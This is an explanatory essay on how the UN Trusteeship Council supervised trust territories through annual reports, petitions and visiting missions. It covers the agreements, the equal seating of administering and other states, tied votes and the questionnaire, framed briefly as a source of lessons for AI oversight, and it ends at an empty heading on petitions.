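# How the United Nations Trusteeship Council supervised trust territories, and what AI oversight could take from it

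## What UN trusteeship was

Under UN trusteeship, seven states governed eleven territories in Africa and the Pacific and answered to the Trusteeship Council, which worked from 1947 to 1994. Each territory had its own trusteeship agreement, a treaty-like text that named the governing state (the Administering Authority) and set the terms on which it held the territory. The aim was for the inhabitants to eventually govern themselves. Until then, the Council read the Administering Authority's annual reports, took complaints from inhabitants and sent small teams to visit the territories. It could recommend changes but not impose them. A company or state that controls an advanced AI system and says it does so for others' benefit claims a somewhat similar position, and whoever oversees it may have no stronger powers than the Council had. The Council's record may therefore be useful to people designing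 AI oversight.

### From mandates to trust territories

The idea was older than the UN. After the First World War, the League of Nations let the victorious powers govern former German and Ottoman territories under mandates, which obliged them to promote the inhabitants' well-being and report to the League every year. Some of these territories had become independent by 1945. The United Nations yearbook for 1946–47 lists the twelve that had not. Britain held Tanganyika, Palestine and parts of Togoland and the Cameroons, and France held the rest of Togoland and the Cameroons. Belgium had Ruanda-Urundi, Australia had New Guinea, New Zealand had Western Samoa, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand shared Nauru. South Africa had South West Africa. The Caroline, Marshall and Mariana Islands were a Japanese mandate that the US Navy was by then running. Ten of the twelve became trust territories.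 South Africa refused to place South West Africa under trusteeship, and no trusteeship followed when Britain gave up Palestine in 1948.

*Chapter XII* of the United Nations Charter of June 1945 (Articles 75 to 85) created a trusteeship system but did not place any territories in it, including the existing mandates. Article 77 opened the system to mandates, territories detached from enemy states and any colony that its owner chose to put in, but left later agreements to settle which territories would enter and on what terms. Article 79 required the consent of "the states directly concerned", including the mandate holder, and Article 80 preserved everyone's existing rights until such an agreement existed. A state that disliked the new terms could therefore keep its old mandate. The Charter barred states from treating this as a reason for delay, but set no deadline.

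In February 1946 the General Assembly invited the mandate holders to submit agreements, preferably by the end of the year. The mandate holders wrote the drafts themselves, and eight reached the Assembly's Fourth Committee, the committee of all member states that dealt with trusteeship, where a sub-committee reviewed them clause by clause. The votes recorded in the United Nations' study of *Article 81*, part of an official record of how UN organs have applied the Charter, show how little the other members could change. Seven of the eight drafts allowed the Administering Authority to run the territory "as an integral part" of its own, which critics feared would lead to annexation. New Zealand dropped the words from its draft for Western Samoa after losing a sub-committee vote 9 to 7. The full Fourth Committee then voted 16 to 15 to remove them from the other agreements, but the states that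 had submitted those drafts refused, and the words stayed. The critics won only a line in the sub-committee's report calling the phrase a matter of administrative convenience. Australia likewise kept the words "in its opinion" in a clause on administrative unions between New Guinea and neighbouring territories, although the sub-committee had voted 8 to 5 to remove them because they seemed to exclude the Council.

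The other members gave way because otherwise there would be no Council. *Chapter XIII* of the United Nations Charter (Articles 86 to 91) divided the Council equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not, so half its seats could not be filled until there were agreements. Five years later, according to the United Nations minutes of a Fourth Committee debate, Guatemala's delegate, Mendoza, recalled that members could either accept the agreements as proposed or postpone the Council indefinitely. In 1946 the Committee approved each agreement by 35 votes to 8, with India, Chile, Yugoslavia and the Soviet bloc against. A last attempt in the full Assembly to reject them all failed by 34 votes to 6. The Assembly approved the eight agreements on 13 December, as the United Nations' *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Fourth Committee* (1946) record, and established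 the Council the next day.

Nauru and the Pacific Islands became trust territories in 1947. Somaliland followed in 1950, administered by Italy, which had lost it in the war. No state ever voluntarily placed one of its own colonies under trusteeship. The Council held its first session from 26 March to 28 April 1947. At its opening, Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, spoke of a "great venture of reassuring, by deeds, the inhabitants of the Trust Territories" (quoted in United Nations, 2020).

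### Aims without a date

Article 76 of the UN Charter lists the trusteeship system's aims, starting with international peace and security. The Council focused most on the second aim, which was to promote the inhabitants' political, economic, social and educational advancement and "their progressive development towards self-government or independence". The Article also calls for respect for human rights without distinction of race, sex, language or religion, and for equal treatment of all UN members and their nationals in trade, social matters and the courts.

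Progress towards "self-government or independence" was to suit each territory's particular circumstances, the freely expressed wishes of its peoples, and the terms of its trusteeship agreement. An Administering Authority could argue over any of these. The "or" also allowed a territory to leave trusteeship by becoming a new state, merging with a neighbour, or governing itself in association with a larger power, and territories eventually took all three routes.

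Neither the Charter nor the first eight agreements set a date for self-government or independence. In 1946 some members proposed an amendment that would have stated a year for the trust territories, and they suggested 1966 for six of the African ones. They argued that governing states usually put off change by saying the people were not ready. Their opponents replied that nobody could know in advance when a people would be ready, that any safe date would be so late that it would disappoint the inhabitants, and that a fixed year would bind the Council as well as the Administering Authority. The sub-committee rejected the amendment by 10 votes to 1. The Fourth Committee then asked for an automatic review of every agreement after ten years, but the states that had drafted the agreements refused that too. The argument about predicting readiness had some force, but rejecting both proposals left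 the timing largely to the Administering Authority, which stood to lose the territory. Only the agreement for Somaliland set a date, promising independence ten years after the Assembly approved it.

### Who governed and who supervised

Under the trusteeship agreements, the Administering Authority governed the territory day to day, making its laws, running its services and controlling its courts. Article 84 of the Charter let it raise volunteer forces in the territory for local defence and order. Its duties covered good government, respect for indigenous law and custom, schooling, land, the suppression of slavery and compulsory labour, and freedom of speech and religion. Most of the agreements spelled these duties out, but Western Samoa's repeated the text of Article 76. For Nauru and New Guinea, the governing states promised only in general terms to follow the Charter and pursue its objectives.

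The Charter also allowed the UN itself to govern a trust territory. Delegates proposed this twice, and members rejected it both times. Somaliland came closest to outside participation in government, where an Advisory Council of Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in Mogadishu to aid and advise the Italian administrator.

The Trusteeship Council worked under the General Assembly's authority, examining what the Administering Authority did and reporting to the Assembly. The Assembly approved the trusteeship agreements and any amendments. For the Pacific Islands, which the United States held as a "strategic area", the Security Council took the Assembly's place. Neither body could rewrite an agreement alone, because Article 79 required the states directly concerned to agree to both the original terms and any amendments.

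Article 87 sets out the means of supervision. The Assembly, and the Council under it, could:

- consider reports from the Administering Authority;
- accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the Administering Authority;
- arrange periodic visits to the territories, at times agreed with the Administering Authority;
- take these and other actions in keeping with the trusteeship agreements.

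Article 88 also required the Council to write a questionnaire, and the Administering Authority to base an annual report to the Assembly on it. This duty to report to the Assembly did not cover the strategic area. The Administering Authority thus took part in every one of the named devices: it wrote the reports, gave its view of the petitions and agreed the timing of the visits. The last item on the list might have let the Council invent others, but neither the Council nor the Assembly relied on it in the mid-1950s, according to the United Nations' study of *Article 87*.

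Each member of the Council had one vote, and a simple majority decided. Infoplease's *trusteeship, territorial* points out that there was no veto. But the Charter gave the Council no power to legislate for a territory, or to fine or dismiss an Administering Authority. During the 1946 negotiations, one delegate proposed that disputes between states over the Western Samoa agreement should go to the Council. Opponents objected that a consultative organ could not do a court's work. The delegate then proposed that the Council might at least mediate, but the sub-committee rejected that too, by 8 votes to 5. The disputes would go to the International Court of Justice.

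The Council's first *Report by the Trusteeship Council to the General Assembly* described what it produced as "conclusions, suggestions and recommendations". The wording was usually mild. In one territory, two appointed members represented the whole indigenous population on the Legislative Council, and the Trusteeship Council recommended that the Administering Authority "continue to give consideration" to increasing the number. The United Nations' study of *Article 76*, which covers the mid-1950s, contains this example and many like it. After deadly riots in the French-administered Cameroons in 1955, France dissolved several political organisations. The Council noted the disorders with regret, observed that dissolving the parties could not be the final solution, and said it hoped French policy would bring political life back to normal.

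Sometimes what the Council hoped for did happen. It hoped that a bill for universal adult suffrage on a single electoral roll would soon pass in one territory, and later learned that it had. Since the bill was already pending, this is weak evidence of influence. A case from Somaliland is slightly stronger evidence. The president of the World Bank had been reluctant to send a mission to study the territory's economy, so the Council recommended that Italy make a formal request and said it hoped the Bank would reconsider. A mission arrived in March 1956. Italy had wanted one anyway, but the Council's support may have helped get its request considered.

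### The eleven territories and the end of the Council's work

The table follows the United Nations' *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination*, in order of ending.

| Trust territory | Administering state | Trusteeship ended | What the territory became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togoland (British) | United Kingdom | 1957 | Part of Ghana, with the Gold Coast |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1960 | Somalia, with British Somaliland |
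| Togoland (French) | France | 1960 | Togo |
| Cameroons (French) | France | 1960 | Cameroon |
| Cameroons (British) | United Kingdom | 1961 | North joined Nigeria, south joined Cameroon |
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 1961 | Tanganyika; since 1964 part of Tanzania |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 1962 | Rwanda and Burundi |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 1962 | Samoa |
| Nauru | Australia, for itself, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | 1968 | Nauru |
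| New Guinea | Australia | 1975 | Part of Papua New Guinea, with Papua |
| Pacific Islands | United States | 1990; Palau 1994 | Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau, all in free association with the United States; the Northern Mariana Islands, a US commonwealth |

Tanganyika became independent in 1961. The United Nations' *Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories (1945-1999)* gives the year as 1963, apparently through a confusion with the independence of Zanzibar, which later united with Tanganyika to form Tanzania.

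Eight of the eleven trusteeships ended between 1957 and 1962, so most of the Council's work on Africa fell into its first decade and a half. After 1975 only the Pacific Islands remained under trusteeship. The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* simplifies slightly when it states that every territory either became independent or voluntarily joined an independent neighbour. The Northern Marianas did neither, and Micronesia, the Marshalls and Palau govern themselves under agreements that leave their defence to the United States.

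Palau's new status took effect on 1 October 1994. The Trusteeship Council had changed its rules that May so that it no longer had to meet every year, and it suspended its work on 1 November. The Security Council formally declared the Palau agreement at an end on 10 November, according to a United Nations study of Article 76.

The Council still exists, and its members are now the five permanent members of the Security Council. The United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* says that, under the amended rules, it meets when its President, a majority of its members, the General Assembly or the Security Council calls for a meeting. It has met briefly every two years to choose officers. In 2023 it elected a British president and a French vice-president, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council Elects President, Vice-President of Seventy-Fourth Session, Adopts Provisional Agenda*. On 12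 December 2025 the two countries swapped posts. The only other business in the United Nations' transcript (2025) was a letter from the Marshall Islands that had arrived the previous afternoon. Earlier that year, in a speech summarised by the United Nations, the Marshall Islands had called for a UN apology for the nuclear tests that the United States carried out there under trusteeship. The chair proposed that the Council's officers consult the Marshallese delegation about the letter, nobody asked to speak, and he adjourned the meeting without setting a date for the next one. Abolishing the Council would require an amendment to the Charter. Various people have suggested new jobs for it instead, but it has not been given one.

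## Equal numbers of administering and non-administering states

The UN Charter divided the Trusteeship Council equally between administering and non-administering states, so the states under supervision held half the votes. Under Article 86, every UN member that administers a trust territory has a seat, as does any permanent member of the Security Council that administers none. The General Assembly then elects enough other states, for three-year terms, to make the two groups equal. The Council therefore had no fixed size. According to a 1946 United Nations paper, it might not need elected members at all if the numbers already matched.

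The Council began with ten members. Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom administered territories, while China, the Soviet Union and the United States did not, so the General Assembly elected Iraq and Mexico to make the numbers equal. When the United States took on the Pacific Islands in July 1947, it became an administering member, and the Assembly had to elect two more states to restore the balance. Italy, which governed Somaliland, had no vote until it joined the UN in December 1955. The Assembly elected one more state to match it, which gave each side seven members. The United Nations' *Article 86* shows the same balance for the rest of the decade.

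Article 89 requires a majority of the members "present and voting". In the United Nations' *Eleventh Meeting* (1947), the minutes show that members argued over what this meant. The Soviet seat was empty that day, and Mexico's delegate, Padilla Nervo, pointed out that a single absence left the administering states in a permanent majority. If abstentions did not count either, he added, seven members could abstain and two of the other three could decide for the whole Council. He suggested requiring a majority of all the members, or two thirds, for important decisions. Belgium's delegate, Ryckmans, replied that Article 89 ruled out a two-thirds requirement. The Council's eventual rule ignored abstentions, so a state could decide the outcome in an evenly divided Council by staying away or abstaining.

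### Governments in place of experts

The League of Nations had assigned supervision to individuals. Its Permanent Mandates Commission had about ten members, whom the League's Council chose for their personal expertise. Most came from countries that held no mandate, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government. They could criticise a mandate holder without committing their own country to anything. But they could only advise the League's Council, and several were former colonial officials.

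The Trusteeship Council ranked higher than its League of Nations predecessor because it was one of the UN's principal organs, and its members were states rather than independent experts. According to the United Nations record, the Secretary-General remarked at the first meeting that the membership was "composed solely of official representatives of Governments". Under Article 86, each state was still to send a "specially qualified person", which preserved some of the earlier emphasis on expertise. Belgium sent Ryckmans, who had been governor-general of the Belgian Congo until 1946. A delegate like him could commit his government to act, which an independent expert could not, but he also had his government's interests to defend.

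The inhabitants had no seats in either body. In 1954 the General Assembly recommended ways for them to take part in the Trusteeship Council's work. The Council took note but adopted no new procedure, although it continued to hear some petitioners. Some administering states included inhabitants in their own delegations. Italy brought Somalia's minister of economic affairs, and New Zealand brought three Samoans. In 1959 Nauru's Local Government Council asked for a representative to join the Australian delegation whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed a visiting mission's report on the island. United Nations records show that Australia had no objection in principle and promised to keep the idea in mind for the next mission's report. Even if Australia agreed, the Nauruan representative would sit with the government whose record the Council was reviewing.

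### What a tie did

Rule 38 of the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1952) required a second vote after a tie, either at the next meeting or after a short recess. If the second vote produced no majority, the proposal failed. The United States had suggested the recess option in 1947, because after a tie on the last day of a session the second vote might otherwise be delayed six months. With everyone present, either side could block a proposal by voting together, but could pass one only if at least one member of the other side supported it or abstained. Most recommendations were for action by an administering state, so a deadlock usually suited the administering side.

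Ties were common. The United Nations' *Article 89* counts 49 proposals that failed because two successive votes tied during the four regular sessions of 1955 and 1956. The second vote broke the tie on only three others, two of which passed. Most of the 49 were parts of draft resolutions on petitions or of recommendations about conditions in a territory. Eight concerned whether to examine particular messages from inhabitants separately as petitions, and three concerned requests to address the Council in person. Administering states could also lose this way, as France did with a draft resolution on the future of French Togoland.

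Most of these proposals were parts of texts that the Council adopted, or alternatives to those texts, so a tie usually weakened a resolution rather than preventing one. Once, two ties left the Council with no proposal on a petition, so it sent the petition back to committee and agreed on a text at the next session. In mid-1956 it failed to adopt any of three competing conclusions about one territory's progress towards self-government. It then voted 7 to 6, with 1 abstention, to print all three in its report to the General Assembly, which at least let the Assembly see what the Council had disagreed about.

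For a petitioner, however, a tie could be final. In mid-1955 a man from the French-administered Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him. The vote was 6 to 6, according to United Nations records, so he did not get his hearing. All twelve members of the Council had voted, including France, which governed his territory. Article 89 of the Charter has no exception for such cases, although Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes. If France voted against the man, as seems likely, a similar rule in the Trusteeship Council would have given him a 6 to 5 majority.

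### The Fourth Committee's different majority

People the Council had refused could turn to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where the seven administering states had only seven of about eighty votes in early 1957. Critics of colonial rule came to hold the majority there, and the Committee was often willing to go further than the Council. In 1952, for example, it took up the eviction of Meru farmers in Tanganyika. But a simple majority was not enough to pass a resolution on trusteeship, which needed a two-thirds vote in the full Assembly.

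The administering states tried to keep petitions in the Council. United Nations minutes record the French delegate, Pignon, describing the Committee as an "organ of appeal" that should act only after the Council had examined a petition. Other UN minutes record the American delegate, Bell, arguing in 1955 that petitioners were making long and costly journeys to raise problems that the Committee did not understand and that the Council or a visiting mission could handle better. His practical point was fair, but following it would have sent petitioners back to a body where the administering states had half the votes. When Britain proposed changing how hearing requests were handled, Czechoslovakia's delegate opposed it. According to the UN summary of his speech, he agreed with Guatemala that hearings linked the Committee to the peoples of the territories, and insisted that the Committee examine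 requests itself.

The Council and the General Assembly's Fourth Committee could reach opposite results. In early 1956 three political organisations from the French Cameroons asked to address the Council, which refused by 7 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. Members who voted against them argued that France had dissolved the organisations and declared them illegal. France had helped to create the ground for refusing to hear its own critics. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee, 638th Meeting* (1957) records the Committee hearing petitioners on the same territory a year later.

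Parity also let half the Council's members resist the Assembly's requests. Seven of the 49 tied proposals concerned steps that the Assembly had recommended. The Council did accept other requests, such as one for a separate account of each territory's progress towards self-government.

### Moderation or self-judgement

The main argument for parity was that it made compromise necessary. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969) quotes Bailey, who counted parity among the reasons for the trusteeship system's success. Neither side could force a resolution through, so both looked for wording the other could accept, and the Council took what he called a "technical rather than political approach". Parity also gave the administering states a reason to keep attending and answering questions. Since the Council could not enforce its recommendations, it helped if some other administering states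 supported them, or at least if those states did not unite against them. An Administering Authority could then less easily dismiss the recommendations as the work of its enemies.

A March 1955 decision on the two Togolands fits this account. El Salvador, India and Syria wanted the Council to send a special mission to study the territories' future. France refused, but offered to let a regular mission do the study. The sponsors rewrote their proposal, and it passed by 11 votes to none, with 1 abstention, so at least five of the six administering states voted for it. Parity only partly explains this outcome, because France relied mainly on its argument that the Charter allowed only periodic visits, and the timing of those visits needed its agreement.

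One objection to parity was that it let governments judge themselves, and the Council repeated the arrangement in its smaller bodies. Visiting missions normally had two members from each side, as did a committee set up in 1950 to examine administrative unions between trust territories and their neighbours. The Standing Committee on Petitions had three from each. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the Three Hundred and Eightieth Meeting* (1956) shows this committee examining complaints from French Togoland with a Frenchman, de Camaret, in the chair and a second French official answering for the administration. A complainant could hardly have regarded de Camaret as neutral, although his presence had one practical benefit. Speaking for France, he offered further inquiries into one petition and promised to speed up overdue comments on two others.

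The administering states' control over outcomes depended on whether each side voted together, and the non-administering side often did not. At that same committee meeting, China's delegate twice proposed referring petitioners to France's explanations, while the Soviet delegate kept pressing for more information. Earlier that year the committee had voted 4 to 2 for a Belgian proposal to drop its usual references to the petitioners in cases from the dissolved Cameroons organisations. With three seats a side, at least one non-administering state must have voted with Belgium. The Council's vote of 7 to 4 against letting an outside lawyer speak for a group in British Togoland also required at least one non-administering vote. Cold War loyalties divided the non-administering states too. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union regularly challenged the credentials of China's delegate and usually lost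 by 10 votes to 4, so at least three non-administering states must have voted with the majority.

Administering states also disagreed with one another, though the clearest cases concern procedure. In the 1947 argument about abstentions, Australia and France opposed the wording that Belgium, New Zealand and the United Kingdom supported. New Zealand later took a middle position on whether administering states should consult the Council before making important administrative changes, saying that the Charter did not require it but good relations made it desirable. Neither case involved voting against a fellow administering state over an inhabitant's grievance. This evidence suggests that the administering side was more united than the non-administering side when its members' conduct was at issue, and so had a better chance of getting its way even though the two sides had equal seats.

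### How parity lapsed

Parity could last only while enough states administered territories. The Assembly could elect non-administering members but could not add administering ones. Permanent members of the Security Council kept their seats when their territories left trusteeship, but they then counted as non-administering. Bailey's *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1959) predicted that the two sides would become unequal in 1960, when Italy would lose its seat and France would become a non-administering member.

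The attendance list in the United Nations' *1168th meeting* (1961) shows five administering states and eight others. Equality returned for a time as elected members left, and a United Nations list from the mid-1960s shows four on each side. Nauru's independence in January 1968 then removed New Zealand from the Council and made the United Kingdom a non-administering member.

| Date | Administering members | Non-administering members |
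|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 7: Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 7: Burma, China, Haiti, India, Paraguay, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |
| July 1961 | 5: Australia, Belgium, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 8: Bolivia, Burma, China, France, India, Paraguay, Soviet Union, United Arab Republic |
| Mid-1960s | 4: Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 4: China, France, Liberia, Soviet Union |
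| 1969 | 2: Australia, United States | 4: China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom |
| After 1975 | 1: United States | 4: China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom |

After 1968, elections could not make the two sides equal. Murray, a scholar of trusteeship cited in *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council*, had calculated that parity needed at least three administering states, two of them permanent members of the Security Council, so that the other three permanent members would match them in number. Only two administering states remained, and only the United States was a permanent member.

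Members disagreed about whether an unequal Council was legal. In 1959 Pakistan's delegate, Husain, told the Assembly that without parity "it is not a Trusteeship Council, but something else", and in 1961 Tunisia's delegate, Slim, warned that the Council's decisions might be invalid. The scholar Toussaint had read Article 86 more narrowly, as requiring equality only in the election of extra members, to stop the administering states from outnumbering the rest. The Soviet delegate said in 1959 that an unequal Council "cannot be permitted", but in 1967 another Soviet delegate adopted the narrower reading and opposed amending the Charter.

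The narrower reading fitted what happened, since the Council continued without equal numbers and nobody amended Article 86. The administering states had lost their guaranteed power to block decisions. But the new non-administering majority was not a bloc of anti-colonial critics, because from 1968 it included France and the United Kingdom, which had governed six of the eleven territories between them, counting Britain's share in Nauru.

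## The questionnaire and the annual report

The Trusteeship Council learned most of what it knew about a territory from the annual report, in which the Administering Authority answered the Council's questionnaire. Under Article 88 of the UN Charter, the questions had to cover the inhabitants' political, economic, social and educational advancement. The duty to report did not extend to the Pacific Islands, but the United States reported on them, and the Trusteeship Council sent its conclusions to the Security Council.

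Rules 68 to 75 of the Council's rules of procedure (1952 edition) set out the detailed procedure. The Council sent its questionnaire to each Administering Authority when the trusteeship agreement took effect. It could change the questions at its discretion, but had to give six months' notice before the first report based on the new version was due. The Administering Authority had to submit 400 copies of its report within six months after the end of each year. It could also send a special representative, an official who knew the territory well, to answer the Council's questions. The representative could not vote or take part in the Council's discussion of its conclusions. The rules set no penalty for a late or incomplete report.

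### The questions

The Council wrote its first questionnaire in eleven days. A committee of Australia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States worked from the League of Nations' old questionnaire and four drafts, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Questionnaire* (1947). One draft came from the UN Secretariat and the others from Britain, France and the United States, three countries that would soon have to answer the questions themselves. The questionnaire still asked hard questions, including what had caused any disorder that required police or troops, whether people who could not pay their taxes had to work them off, and how many had done so that year.

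The Council meant to revise this text in November 1947 but appointed a committee to do so only in July 1950. The committee's March 1952 draft, in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Revision of the Provisional Questionnaire*, had 188 questions in eleven parts, plus 22 statistical appendices.

| Parts of the 1952 draft | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction; status; outside relations; law and order | 13 | Do the indigenous inhabitants have the same rights as nationals of the governing country? |
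| Political advancement | 15 | By what policy will the territory reach self-government or independence, and what problems remain? |
| Economic advancement | 50 | How much revenue comes from the indigenous inhabitants, and how much spending benefits them? |
| Social advancement | 69 | Do the inhabitants know that they can petition the UN? |
| Educational advancement | 37 | Do any schools segregate children by race, colour or religion? |
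| Publications; UN recommendations; summary | 4 | What has the government done about earlier recommendations? |

One numbered question could contain a dozen others. On compulsory labour, for example, the drafters asked who could order it, how heavy a carrier's load could be and how far from home he might have to take it. They also asked for the number of cinemas. Few territories could produce all the statistics, so the committee agreed to accept whatever figures a government had until its statistical services improved.

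The questionnaire also set out how governments should divide up a population. "Indigenous inhabitants" were the descendants of people traditionally established in the territory, together with anyone living under local customary law. Everyone else was an "immigrant inhabitant", so an Asian family that had lived in Tanganyika for generations would still normally count as immigrants. Tanganyika had indigenous, European and Asian "sections of the population", while Nauru had indigenous, European and Chinese ones. Governments had to count voters, civil servants and taxed incomes by section. This made unequal treatment easier to see, but it also encouraged the Council to view each territory as a set of racial groups.

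The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* (1952) show that members argued about the form of the answers when the draft reached the full Council on 26 March 1952. Britain and Belgium wanted to let governments write a continuous narrative, as long as it covered every question and had an index. They also wanted to let them leave out facts unchanged since an earlier report. China, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador replied that Article 88 required direct answers to direct questions, and that new delegations could not always find old reports. El Salvador's delegate suspected that the administering states had some special reason for preferring narrative. He did not name one, but a government can skip an awkward question more easily in a narrative than in a numbered list of answers.

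The Council approved a final text on 6 June 1952. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Questionnaire, as approved by the Trusteeship Council at its 414th meeting* (1952) runs to 48 pages and applied to every territory, although Article 88 of the UN Charter seems to call for separate questionnaires. The Council could change its questions at any time, but it seldom did so quickly. In late 1953 the General Assembly asked El Salvador, Haiti, India and Syria to work out how to adapt the questionnaire. United Nations' *Article 88* records that by mid-1956 the four countries had produced proposals for only one territory, New Guinea, and that the Council had postponed those to hear Australia's views. The four countries had decided not to adapt the questions for six other territories, because some territories might soon leave trusteeship. New Guinea eventually got its own questionnaire, according to a later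 United Nations study.

### New Guinea's report for 1951–52

In mid-1953 the Council examined Australia's report on New Guinea for the year ended 30 June 1952, together with a report by a visiting mission. According to the United Nations study of Article 87, an examination usually began with a statement by the special representative (Jones, for New Guinea) on recent developments, which let him bring an old report up to date. Members then questioned him, usually over several meetings, and gave their own views of the administration in a general debate. The Council then appointed a drafting committee.

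For New Guinea, the committee produced 22 paragraphs of conclusions and recommendations. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* for 20 July 1953 show that the Council voted on them one at a time. All 22 passed, and none received more than one vote against. Australia abstained on every paragraph. Its delegate, Loomes, said this did not imply any specific objection, and that his government would have to consider most of the matters raised.

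The Soviet delegate, Zonov, thought the text far too mild. It contained nothing on wages, hiring or working conditions, and did not propose returning land that the inhabitants had lost. The committee had described Australia's advance into areas outside its control as "peaceful penetration", although armed patrols carried it out. Zonov also complained that the paragraph on corporal punishment fell short of the General Assembly's call for immediate abolition. He proposed a legislature for New Guinea separate from the bodies it shared with the neighbouring Australian colony of Papua. Loomes answered that the trusteeship agreement allowed the union with Papua and that another committee was already studying it. The Soviet proposal lost by 6 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions.

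The Council then adopted a working paper on conditions in New Guinea as the basic text of a chapter in its report to the General Assembly. It added its recommendations at the end of the relevant sections. Members had until six o'clock that evening to choose which of their individual observations to keep in the chapter. A delegation that had lost the vote, such as the Soviet one, could use these observations to put its criticisms before the Assembly.

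### Answering for earlier recommendations

The Council used each new report to check whether governments had acted on its earlier advice. Question 187 of the 1952 draft required governments to describe "in detail" what they had done about UN resolutions and recommendations, including those on petitions. In its chapter on a territory, the Council then set out its previous recommendations on each topic beside the government's account of its response. This layout would make it easy to notice if a government had no action to report.

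The Dominican Republic's delegate, de Marchena, relied on this procedure in the New Guinea case. He supported a recommendation that Australia explain the trusteeship system to people in the territory, and said he expected its next report to describe the steps taken. He also wanted a full account of Australia's plans for hospitals. Loomes objected to the paragraph on health, which asked for "definitive plans", saying that the trusteeship system did not require a government to get the Council's approval for what it intended to do.

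Vague advice weakened the procedure. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records* for 3 June 1954, Belgium's delegate, Ryckmans, complained that many recommendations were routine. He saw no point in telling governments every year to develop medical and educational services, and wanted the Council to intervene only when progress was too slow for the territory's means. As an administering state, Belgium had an interest in receiving fewer recommendations. But he was right that a government had to do little to satisfy such advice, since it could truthfully answer by listing a few new clinics and schools.

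### The government's own account

The Council judged each Administering Authority on facts that the Authority itself had mostly supplied. The 1952 draft asked each government to assess its own progress and to describe public opinion in the territory. The Council also learned from petitions and visiting missions, but these did not cover everything in a report.

In one vote on New Guinea, the Council encouraged Australia to repeat a community development project despite knowing very little about it. Syria proposed that the Council take note of the project, which was on Tabar Island, and suggest similar ones elsewhere with UN technical assistance. De Marchena pointed out that the Council had received no precise description of the project, and that the visiting mission had not gone to the island and had mentioned the project only briefly. He voted for the proposal anyway, on good faith. Australia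 objected to the offer of UN help, which Loomes said implied that his government's own resources were inadequate. The proposal passed by 7 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

Members could question a government's special representative about its account. In the 1954 debate, New Zealand's delegate, Munro, complained that members often treated special representatives like witnesses under cross-examination. Ryckmans thought that some questions were meant to provoke controversy, and reminded the Council that governments did not have to send a special representative, though in practice they always did. Syria's delegate, Asha, denied that anyone had been cross-examined. He said that members were only trying to make sense of unclear reports, and that governments benefited from sending someone who could explain them.

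Australia suggested giving special representatives the questions in writing beforehand. The Council had some experience of this, since one of its volumes contains written replies about Nauru and the Pacific Islands for the year to June 1949. Advance notice might have produced fuller answers, but it would also have given a government more time to prepare a defence. Special representatives also benefited from access to the drafting committees. Asha said that most of them attended and that the arguments often started again there, although rule 75 kept them out of the Council's own discussion of its conclusions.

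### Late reports and too much paper

The Council examined most African reports at its January session, a little more than a year after the end of the year they covered. In January 1956, for example, it was due to consider conditions in 1954. If it recommended a change, it might have to wait until the following January to examine the government's response. It examined reports on New Guinea, Nauru and the Pacific Islands about a year after their reporting year ended in June, and those on Somaliland and Western Samoa about six months after theirs ended.

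Part of the delay came from the six-month limit for submitting reports, which most governments missed. The United Nations study of Article 88 lists only the reports on Somaliland and Western Samoa as exceptions, and even those sometimes arrived shortly before the session at which the Council examined them. India's delegate, Dayal, said in 1954 that he had received reports too late for his government to study them and send him instructions. The Secretariat's working papers, which summarised conditions in each territory, reached members only a day or two before an examination. Dayal suggested changing the reporting years for Somaliland and Western Samoa, but Munro replied that the Council had already had the dates changed once. Australia promised to try to be punctual and asked for leniency if it failed.

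The Council also produced too much paperwork of its own. The General Assembly had asked for a comprehensive account of every territory, so the Council repeated a lot of background each year. In 1954 the Secretary-General proposed several ways to shorten the documents. Members could comment on a subject while questioning the special representative, instead of waiting for the general debate. They could submit draft recommendations in writing, and the Secretariat could condense their individual observations. He also suggested giving the Assembly a full report on each territory only every third year, with shorter updates in between.

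The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, objected that the cuts would mostly affect the non-administering states. If one administering state opposed a recommendation, he said, the other five would side with that state and the tie would defeat the proposal. The critics' views would then appear only as individual observations, which the Secretary-General wanted to condense. Tsarapkin exaggerated the unity of the administering side, but ties did defeat many proposals, so these observations mattered. Haiti's delegate, Dorsinville, worried about losing the repeated background, which helped new members catch up. His delegation had few staff and little access to old documents. France's delegate, Pignon, supported the three-year cycle but doubted that members had the self-discipline to make the other proposals work.

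Later in 1954, the Assembly approved the three-year cycle on a trial basis for every territory except Somaliland. The full report would coincide with the Council's examination of a visiting mission's report, when the Council had the most information. Administering Authorities still had to report every year, and the Council still examined their reports. But in two years out of three, Assembly delegates who wanted the full background would have to look up an older report, as Dorsinville had feared.

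## How a petition was handled

Petitions gave the Trusteeship Council accounts of a territory that were not written by the government administering it. Rules 76 to 93 of the Council's rules of procedure (United Nations, 1952 edition) set out how it handled them. Anyone, including people living outside the trust territories, could petition by letter or telegram about a territory's affairs or the trusteeship system itself.

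Most petitioners lived in the territories. A United Nations study of the Council's practice up to 1954 mentions tribal organisations, political parties, trade unions and cooperatives, as well as individuals who complained about lost property, imprisonment, wages, elections, refused scholarships or abuses by officials. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions Concerning Tanganyika* (1958) lists seven petitions, six of which came from individual men.

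### Three ways to send a petition

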